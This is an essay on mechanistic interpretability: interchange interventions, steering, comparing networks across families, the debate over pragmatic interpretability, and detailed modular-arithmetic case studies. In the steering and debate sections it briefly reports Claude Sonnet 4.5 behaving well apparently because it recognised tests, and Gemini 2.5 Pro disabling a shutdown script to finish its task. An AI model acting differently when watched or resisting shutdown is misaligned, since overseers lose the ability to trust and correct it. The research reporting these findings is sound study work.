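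*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at that location. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the activations at that location with the saved ones. This kind of activation patching is called an *interchange intervention*. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

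Other hypotheses lead to other predictions. If the location held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the whole sum and the output copied it, the output would be 15. If nothing later in the network used the location's value, the output would stay at 6. A single match could be luck, so Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs. The researcher also has to run the same test on the location that is supposed to hold z. A *probe*, a small model trained to read information off activations, can't replace these tests because it may find information that the network never uses.

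*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the general condition as an agreement between two procedures. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result into the terms of the algorithm, or she can translate first and make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, if i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from network states to algorithm states, then

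τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

An algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still fail this condition. *Causal Abstraction* contains a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes three activations, which are the first number minus the second, the second minus the first (each set to 0 if negative), and the sum of the two numbers. Its output is half the total of the three activations. For 3 and 7, the activations are 0, 4 and 10, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by dropping the sum, combining the other two activations, and keeping only which number is larger. The resulting algorithm is "if the first number is at least as large, output it; otherwise output the second".

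They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. In a run on 7 and 3, the first two activations are 4 and 0. If a researcher inserts them into a run on 3 and 7, the algorithm will pick the first number and output 3, but the network will output half of 4 + 0 + 10, which is 7. If she inserts the activations from a run on 9 and 1 instead, the network will output 9, which is neither of its inputs. The description "add the difference to the sum and halve the result" is about as short and predicts both results correctly. Either description predicts the outputs of the unmodified network, but a researcher who plans to intervene needs the second.

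#### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, which is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the correct output for all four combinations. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

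A wrong hypothesis can also score above zero. If the location in the adding network held only x, the prediction for x + y would still be correct whenever the two inputs had the same y, so the accuracy would be 10%. The score also depends on which interventions researchers try and how they count errors. In another example from *Causal Abstraction*, one model gives the last digit of a sum and the other gives the sum of the last digits. For 27 + 15, these are 2 and 12. The two models agree for 55 of the 100 pairs of last digits and differ by 10 for the rest. A researcher could report an accuracy of 55%, an average error of 4.5 or a worst error of 10. The worst error is the most useful of these if she is worried about rare failures.

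In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT, a transformer, got 88.5% of a difficult test set right, while an older kind of network got 46.3%. The researchers compared both with an algorithm that works out how matching phrases are related and then combines the results. BERT partly matched the algorithm under interchange interventions, but the older network didn't. The partial match is better evidence about how BERT succeeds than its test score, although it leaves some of BERT's behaviour unexplained.

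The variables of an algorithm rarely correspond to single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore swaps activations along directions instead of neuron by neuron. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for directions that make the interchange interventions agree with the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to the language model Alpaca, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, with ordinary base-10 addition. The search has to be restricted because a flexible enough mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves.

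### Changing one behaviour and leaving the rest alone

It is easy to change a network's behaviour, but much harder to change one behaviour without affecting others. In the earlier two-neuron example, adding five units of the direction for blue, (0.6, 0.8), also raised the score of a feature with direction (1, 0) by 3. Someone who knows both directions can instead add (0, 6.25), which raises the score for blue by 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and leaves the other score unchanged.

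That solution doesn't work for large dictionaries. The layer of GPT-2 described earlier has 768 activations, and its dictionary has 25,000 entries. Unless some direction happens to be orthogonal to all the other entries, any change to the activations will alter the score of at least one of them. Researchers therefore have to accept some side effects and measure them.

Suppose someone edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. She can check four things:

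- *Rewordings*: the new answer should appear however someone phrases the question.
- *Consequences*: the model should now say that a visitor to the tower needs to travel to Italy.
- *Neighbouring facts*: the Louvre should still be in Paris.
- *Unrelated text*: the model should predict it as well as before.

An edit might change the model's answer to 98 of 100 rewordings of a question and disturb 3 of 100 neighbouring facts. A cruder edit, which made the model answer "Rome" to most questions about landmarks, might change the answer to all 100 rewordings but disturb 60 of the neighbouring facts. The cruder edit would look better if only the results on the rewordings were reported.

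Steering requires similar checks at each strength, because a larger vector usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes the size of an edit comparable with the displacements that interchange interventions produce, which helps show whether the edit has pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

Side effects can also change what an experiment shows. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers made the vector that reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated. They took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The natural explanation is that the model had behaved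 well because it recognised the tests, but subtracting the vector might also have affected something else, such as the model's tendency to behave well, and so caused the bad behaviour directly. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

As with other interventions, a clean edit shows understanding only if the researcher can predict which edit will be clean, or what side effects a new edit will have.

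### Carrying an explanation over to another network

Researchers usually explain one network at a time, but they want their explanations to apply to others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. In the paper, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, up to a stated error. Two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The definition refers to whole sets of networks because the mapping between algorithms and circuits can be many-to-many.

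Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their procedure, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task.
2. Record the activations of both networks and their variants on the same inputs.
3. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, then do the same for the second network. Activations count as similar if a linear formula can convert one set into the other with little error.
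4. Repeat this n times and count the number of comparisons, s, in which a network was at least as similar to its own variant. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 repetitions there are 200 comparisons. If the networks use the same algorithm, each network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so s is about 100 and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 200 and the score is 0.

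Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and turned each into a transformer with hand-coded weights. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, for a total of 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

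Sun and Toneva next compared language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that two GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and that models in the Pythia family use another. The scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights by studying one with 160 million instead.

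This would save a lot of work, but the evidence for it is limited. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts were outside the circuit, and they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. The Pythia models also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The experiment with hand-coded networks is more convincing on this point, because variants of the same algorithm had different architectures.

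Sun and Toneva's third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score across all tokens was 0.48, which is hard to interpret because different sorting algorithms had scored almost as high. The score was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected this because predicting these tokens depends more on grammar than on meaning. For articles and prepositions, the score was no different from the average.

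How far an explanation transfers also depends on how much it leaves out. A description that includes every weight applies to just one network, while "it gives the right answer" applies to every network that does so, however it works. Sun and Toneva measure the spread of an algorithm's implementations and prove that as the spread grows, similar activations provide a weaker guarantee that two algorithms are equivalent. A researcher can therefore make an explanation transfer more widely by making it vaguer, but she can then predict the effects of fewer interventions in each network. The most direct test of transfer would be to use an explanation of one network to predict the effects of interventions on another. Congruity compares activations, so a high score is a reason to try that test but doesn't replace it.

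### Building a replacement part

A researcher who writes a network's weights by hand has to fill gaps that could go unnoticed in a verbal explanation. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how the image classifier InceptionV1 builds a group of curve-detecting neurons from detectors for lines and simpler curves, and they used the same ideas to write weights for artificial curve detectors. A researcher can then compare the artificial neurons' responses with those of the originals, and test how well the rest of the network works with the artificial ones in place.

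Building a replacement part is different from building a new network for the same task. RASP, the language Sun and Toneva used for their six algorithms, lets people turn a program into a transformer. Such a transformer is useful for checking interpretability methods because the person who wrote the program knows how it works. It shows that a transformer can use that algorithm, but not that any trained transformer does.

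Training can also give a network a known structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a method that performs interchange interventions during training and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those of a chosen algorithm. Researchers don't have to write the weights themselves, but the method again produces a new network rather than explaining an existing one.

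In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes a test closer to the curve-detector work. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use only that explanation to estimate the feature's activation on new text, and replace the real activations with the estimates. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. For example, if the explanation is "active at colour words" but the feature is also active at "sad", the estimate should be high for "blue" but will be too low for "sad". The model may then make worse predictions, which would reveal the error even though the explanation sounded plausible.

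Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field has devised, so researchers use weaker ones. He still sees progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation left out the MLPs. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit with average values. But they had trained these models to have simpler circuits, which Gao admits makes the comparison harder. He also says that neurons outside the chosen circuits are generally much less interpretable.

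### The dispute over what counts as progress

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete explanations. It now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a *proxy task*, a related task the team can test on current models. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if the simpler ones fail.

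Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave several reasons for this change in his December 2025 talk. Researchers easily fool themselves, he said, and an objective task helps prevent this. His team spent the first half of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but he doubts they learned much from this. They learned more from trying to use SAEs for something. SAEs were good for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than steering vectors and linear probes for detecting or changing a concept researchers had already chosen. Nanda also argues that current models are capable enough for researchers to study safety problems directly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simple subtraction worked, and the long effort to reverse-engineer networks had contributed nothing.

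His examples are good evidence about which methods give control but weaker evidence about understanding, because a steering vector can work for reasons nobody knows. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the proposal, makes this objection. It distinguishes two measures of success: how much researchers learn about a model and how well they can intervene on it. A method can do well on either and badly on the other. The essay also predicts that the second measure will displace the first. Studying a network's internals takes extra work, and if researchers judge the results only against simpler methods on a task, only projects that improve performance will survive, whether or not anyone learned from them.

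The essay discusses a method in which one language model describes another model's activations in words. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the describing model may mention thoughts that the activations don't contain. Such descriptions could improve a monitoring score and still mislead people about the model. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

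The Google DeepMind team defends proxy tasks by arguing that they can themselves require understanding, as when researchers discover a hidden goal trained into a model or predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. In one investigation, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro on a series of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished. From its written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

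This is a real test of understanding on the manipulability account, because the researchers used an explanation to choose an intervention. But the test concerned the model's response to its instructions, and the researchers didn't need to know anything about the mechanism inside. The defence therefore works for tasks in which researchers have to commit to an explanation or a prediction, but not for tasks in which they can try many methods and keep whichever scores best.

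Gao defends the older ambition on practical grounds. He thinks a mechanistic explanation can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, such as that a model is secretly scheming or that it isn't. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a future model. He argues that ambitious research does get feedback, because researchers can measure how well their explanations replace real activations. AlgZoo, the Alignment Research Center's set of tiny networks, provides a similar measure.

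A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve the problem, since being sure of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. A researcher could settle for good but uncertain arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these, but says they are hard to make in practice, partly because networks can compensate for the loss of a part, and adds that anyone who settles for them may as well call their work pragmatic. Christopher Potts, one of Geiger's co-authors, is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and they are closed,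 deterministic systems.

Some of these claims are about understanding, while others are about control or how researchers should spend their time, and different evidence is relevant to each kind.

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors beat SAEs at changing a concept chosen in advance | Control | Comparisons on the same task, including side effects |
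| A task score can improve without anyone understanding the network better | Understanding | Cases where a method works but its users can't predict its effects elsewhere |
| No person could fully understand a large model | Understanding | Whether faithful explanations stay manageable as models grow |
| Safety methods last longer if people know why they work | The practical value of understanding | How well understood and poorly understood methods do on later models |
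| Judging projects by task scores will drive out research on understanding | How researchers respond to incentives | Which projects continue after teams adopt such scores |
| More interpretability researchers should work on proxy tasks | Research priorities | The likely benefits of each kind of work, the time available and how many people already do it |

Nanda could be right about the last claim even if the essay is right about the two scoreboards, because a useful intervention may be worth having before anyone can explain it. Gao could be right that understanding has great practical value even if it would take too long to achieve. The commenter who doubts that full understanding is possible still likes most of the ambitious research programmes and wants some researchers to continue them, partly because the programmes' results seem more likely to apply to future systems very different from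 today's.

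## One network under both tests: modular addition

Modular addition is addition that starts again from 0 at a fixed number, as on a clock, where four hours after 10 is 2. Small networks trained to do it are among the most thoroughly studied in the field, so they are a good case for comparing the two accounts of understanding. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to compute a + b mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113.

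Their network has about 227,000 weights and one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

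### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number n as a point on a circle at angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. The point has coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). The network then combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

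sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

Adding 10 and 5 on an ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers and k = 1, illustrates the steps. The angles are 300° and 150°, so the points are (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5). The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the sum is the point (0, 1), at 90°. The score for c is then sin(30° × c), which is 1 for c = 3, 0.866 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9. The highest score gives the correct answer, 3.

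With 113 numbers, a single circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next best, which scores 0.9985. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away, would score 2.59.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

The weights show this structure directly. A 113 × 512 matrix maps the neurons' outputs to the scores, and Nanda and colleagues approximated it using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a simple formula with a single frequency.

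To test whether the network depends on this structure, they changed parts of it and measured the *loss*, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
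| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Removing the parts that the explanation treats as noise slightly improved the network, and removing the parts it treats as essential made the network worse than random guessing.

The explanation also helped the researchers study how the network had learned. At each stage of training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores (*restricted loss*) and with only those frequencies removed (*excluded loss*). The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation mechanism, but its results on new pairs stayed poor. Those results improved only when the network shed what it had memorised, under a training rule that penalises large weights. Restricted loss began to fall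 well before the sudden improvement, but the researchers could not predict when the improvement would come. Barez and colleagues report that Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between the memorising circuit and the general one, and used this idea to predict new effects, such as a network that has generalised going back to memorising.

### Grading the explanation

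How well the explanation does as a compression depends on what it has to reproduce. For the answers alone, "a + b mod 113" is much shorter than any description of circles, but it applies equally to every network that gets the sums right. For the scores, the explanation does very well. There are 113³, or about 1.44 million of them, and five frequencies and five strengths account for 95% of their variance. Naming the frequencies takes about 29 bits. For the weights, the saving is smaller. The ten directions reduce the matrix of 57,856 numbers to 5,120. (As with AlphaZero, the training script would regenerate the weights without explaining them.)

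Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons compute the output from the input.

The explanation correctly predicted which interventions would do damage, and it held broadly for networks with other random starting points, depths and prime moduli. But all the tests in the table remove something or replace it with an approximation. A harder test would be to rotate the five points for a + b by the angles that correspond to 3 and check whether the answer rises by 3, as the explanation predicts.

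In early 2023, this was about as good an explanation of a whole trained network as anyone had, by either test. Later work mostly kept its account of the five frequencies and the final scores, but changed its account of what the network computes in between.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add mod 59. They called the method above the *Clock*. It has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that it always gave a and b equal weight, the network still learned to add, but by a method they called the *Pizza*.

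The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint for 10 and 5 is (−0.183, −0.183), at an angle of 225°. Doubling this gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. The midpoint for 1 and 2 is at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The network can double an angle approximately without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

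The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. On the clock face, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 both end up there, although their answers are 0 and 2. The score therefore has an additional factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network by removing all but one circle from each. The Clock network's accuracy then didn't depend on the difference between a and b, but the Pizza network's fell to zero at certain differences. For one of these circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had applied the 2023 explanation to both networks would have wrongly predicted how the removal affected one of them, even though both always gave the right answer before the removal.

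Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the researchers gradually restored normal attention, and some seemed to be hybrids. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### Neurons as rectangles

Zhong and colleagues knew that the Pizza network's MLP doubles angles because they had run it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it does so. Each neuron has its own offset φ. Its activation is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), or 0 if that is negative, and it adds to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). If the offsets are spread around the circle, adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, writing ReLU for "set negative values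 to 0", is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. When a + b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

Yip and colleagues measure compression by how much work it takes to check the MLP's behaviour. Running it on all 3,481 inputs takes about 228 million multiplications. A check based only on the weights should take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of weights, which is closer to 70,000. Their explanation made such a check possible, but it could guarantee only that the rectangles in the trained network were off by no more than 48 to 70%, when they were actually off by 3 to 5%. The difference arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers found no computationally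 efficient way to prove how much. Gross and colleagues had encountered the same problem with their networks that find the largest number.

The explanation fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Among those 100, the rectangles were off by less than 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

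They also found that the Clock formula fitted the complete scores of their main Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. Running every input had not revealed this. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second response raises the right answer's score where the Pizza is weakest, when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they hardly affected the answers. Their experiment kept only one circle at a time, which removed the correction and may be why the Pizza formula fitted so well there.

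### One algorithm or several

If small changes in design lead to different algorithms, researchers may have to explain every network from scratch. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

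The algorithm McCracken and colleagues describe resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a large number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 times 13. 113 is prime and can't be factored this way, but a neuron can do something similar. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around a circle, and a neuron is active for a run of neighbours in that order. The right answer is the one number that is in the groups for all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough to give the right answer among 113 numbers a 90% chance of winning by more than 0.6, and the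 2023 network used five.

They tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers by replacing neurons with fitted waves, and the networks usually stayed accurate. The input to nearly all first-layer neurons was a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no multiplication. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The first-layer neurons of both showed the disc of midpoints typical of the Pizza. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

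That conclusion may be too strong. It comes from the same group as the claim of a common algorithm, and the theorem behind it assumes neurons of the simple kind just described, which rules out the Clock from the start. There is good evidence that trained networks satisfy this assumption, and the work by Yip and colleagues shows how a Pizza mechanism can produce Clock-like scores. But neither result alone explains why, with only one circle left, accuracy depended on the difference between a and b in one example network but not the other. The common algorithm can't explain this either, because it covers both kinds of network. It applies to more networks than the Clock or the Pizza does, but it predicts less about each one.

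The number of frequencies varies too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network without attention whose neurons together cover the full range of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that such networks use only a handful of frequencies when they have another layer or learn their own representation of the inputs. The researchers don't know why. "Five frequencies" is therefore a short description of only some networks that add.

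In at least one case, an explanation that seemed not to transfer did transfer once the numbers were put in a different order. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular *multiplication* use every frequency rather than a short list. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Mod 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 4, or 3² by 3⁴, one can add the exponents to get 6, which wraps around to 0, so the product is 3⁰ = 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the list of frequencies becomes short.

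*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama, a large language model, uses the same base-10 method for months, weekdays and ordinary sums. Nobody could have predicted this method from the small networks alone.

### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where "adding" two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on this task and explained them with a generalisation of the Clock.

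On their account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix for the combination. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is largest when c is right. If the matrices are rotations, it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score. For five objects, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%, and removing the rest made no difference.

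Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that check where a single object goes. Two rearrangements combined move object i to place j only if the first sends i to some middle place and the second sends that place to j. One half of a neuron's input is a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, that depends on where the first rearrangement sends i. The other half is the number for the place that the second rearrangement sends to j, with its sign reversed. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, object i doesn't end up in place j. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of object and place, the network can identify all 120 rearrangements. Stander and colleagues tested this circuit with causal experiments modelled on those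 of Geiger's team.

Both teams could find causal support because their accounts predict nearly the same scores. For the more important of Chughtai's two kinds of matrix, the diagonal total is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The score for c is then the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2. A network that checked each object and place would rank the answers the same way. Keeping the predicted part of the scores and deleting the rest therefore can't show which account is right, because the accounts differ over how the neurons compute the scores.

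Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found further structure in the neurons and used it to write compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. In an ablation, the remaining parts can still work in ways the explanation leaves out, so the network can pass even if nobody knows how those parts work together. A proof can't rely on anything missing from the explanation, so a gap leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof. Proofs are therefore a good way to find out that two explanations with causal support are both incomplete, as Wu's team judged these two to be. McCracken and colleagues instead hold that Stander's team refuted the general claim about matrices, and they regard the object-and-place checks as another case of their own common algorithm.

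### Many explanations of one tiny network

Two teams studied the permutation networks, and each proposed a serious explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations an exhaustive search would find. They trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. By the field's usual criteria, they found no unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of that network.

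A made-up network shows the difficulty with the obvious remedy, which is to choose the shortest explanation that passes. The network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" if exactly one of them is 1. The first pair of neurons computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and adds the first minus twice the second to a total. The second pair computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and adds their sum to the same total. The network answers "true" if the total is above 0.5.

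| a | b | First pair contributes | Second pair contributes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | False |

Either pair can do the task alone, so either is a sufficient circuit. Each has two neurons, so choosing one as the shorter would be arbitrary, and it would leave out half of what the network does. Which algorithm is shorter also depends on the language used to write them. "(a or b) and not (a and b)" takes four gates if the only gates are AND, OR and NOT, while "(a and not b) or (b and not a)" takes five. If "x and not y" counts as one gate, each takes three.

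More interventions help here. If a researcher sets ReLU(a + b − 1) to 0 when both inputs are 1, the total rises from 0 to 2 and the answer changes to "true". Someone who had explained the network by the second pair alone would have expected no change. A description has to include both pairs to predict both this result and the original answers, so it will be longer than either description that passed the first test.

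The networks that add mod 59 present the same problem. For the main Pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied, the Clock formula is shorter than the Pizza formula and leaves one-seventh as much of the variance in the scores unexplained. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the smaller errors save about 1.4 bits for each of the 205,379 scores, or some 288,000 bits. A researcher who wanted the shortest description of the scores would choose the Clock and would be wrong about how the network does most of its computation. She could correct the mistake only by also requiring the description to reproduce the neurons' activations or the effects of removing a circle.

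## Short descriptions that give no control

The Clock formula fits the main Pizza network's scores very well, but someone using it to plan an intervention could easily choose the wrong one. Other descriptions of networks are also short and accurate in some respect but don't help anyone intervene. The clearest examples come from engineers, who compress networks so that they need fewer computing resources to run.

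### Compressed copies

Engineers have several ways to shrink a network. In *quantisation*, they store each weight with fewer bits. In *pruning*, they remove weights that seem to matter little, often those closest to zero. In *distillation*, they train a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

Suppose an engineer takes a network with a million 32-bit weights, removes 90% of them and stores the rest at eight bits. Each remaining weight also needs about 20 bits to record its position, so the network now takes about 100,000 × (8 + 20) = 2.8 million bits, less than a tenth of the original 32 million. If it still gives nearly the same outputs, it is a short and nearly faithful description of the original network. But anyone who couldn't understand the original will understand the new one no better, because it contains the same arithmetic with fewer and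 less precise numbers.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a compressed network is faithful to the original. Two image classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 pictures right could disagree about as many as 200 of them. In *Neural Network Compression*, Mason-Williams (2024) therefore examined how far compressed networks diverge from the originals in what they compute. Quantised and pruned networks remained similar to the originals, but distilled students differed from their teachers about as much as independently trained networks differ from each other. Mason-Williams concluded that distillation doesn't compress the teacher and is better seen as a regulariser, a helpful constraint on the student's training.

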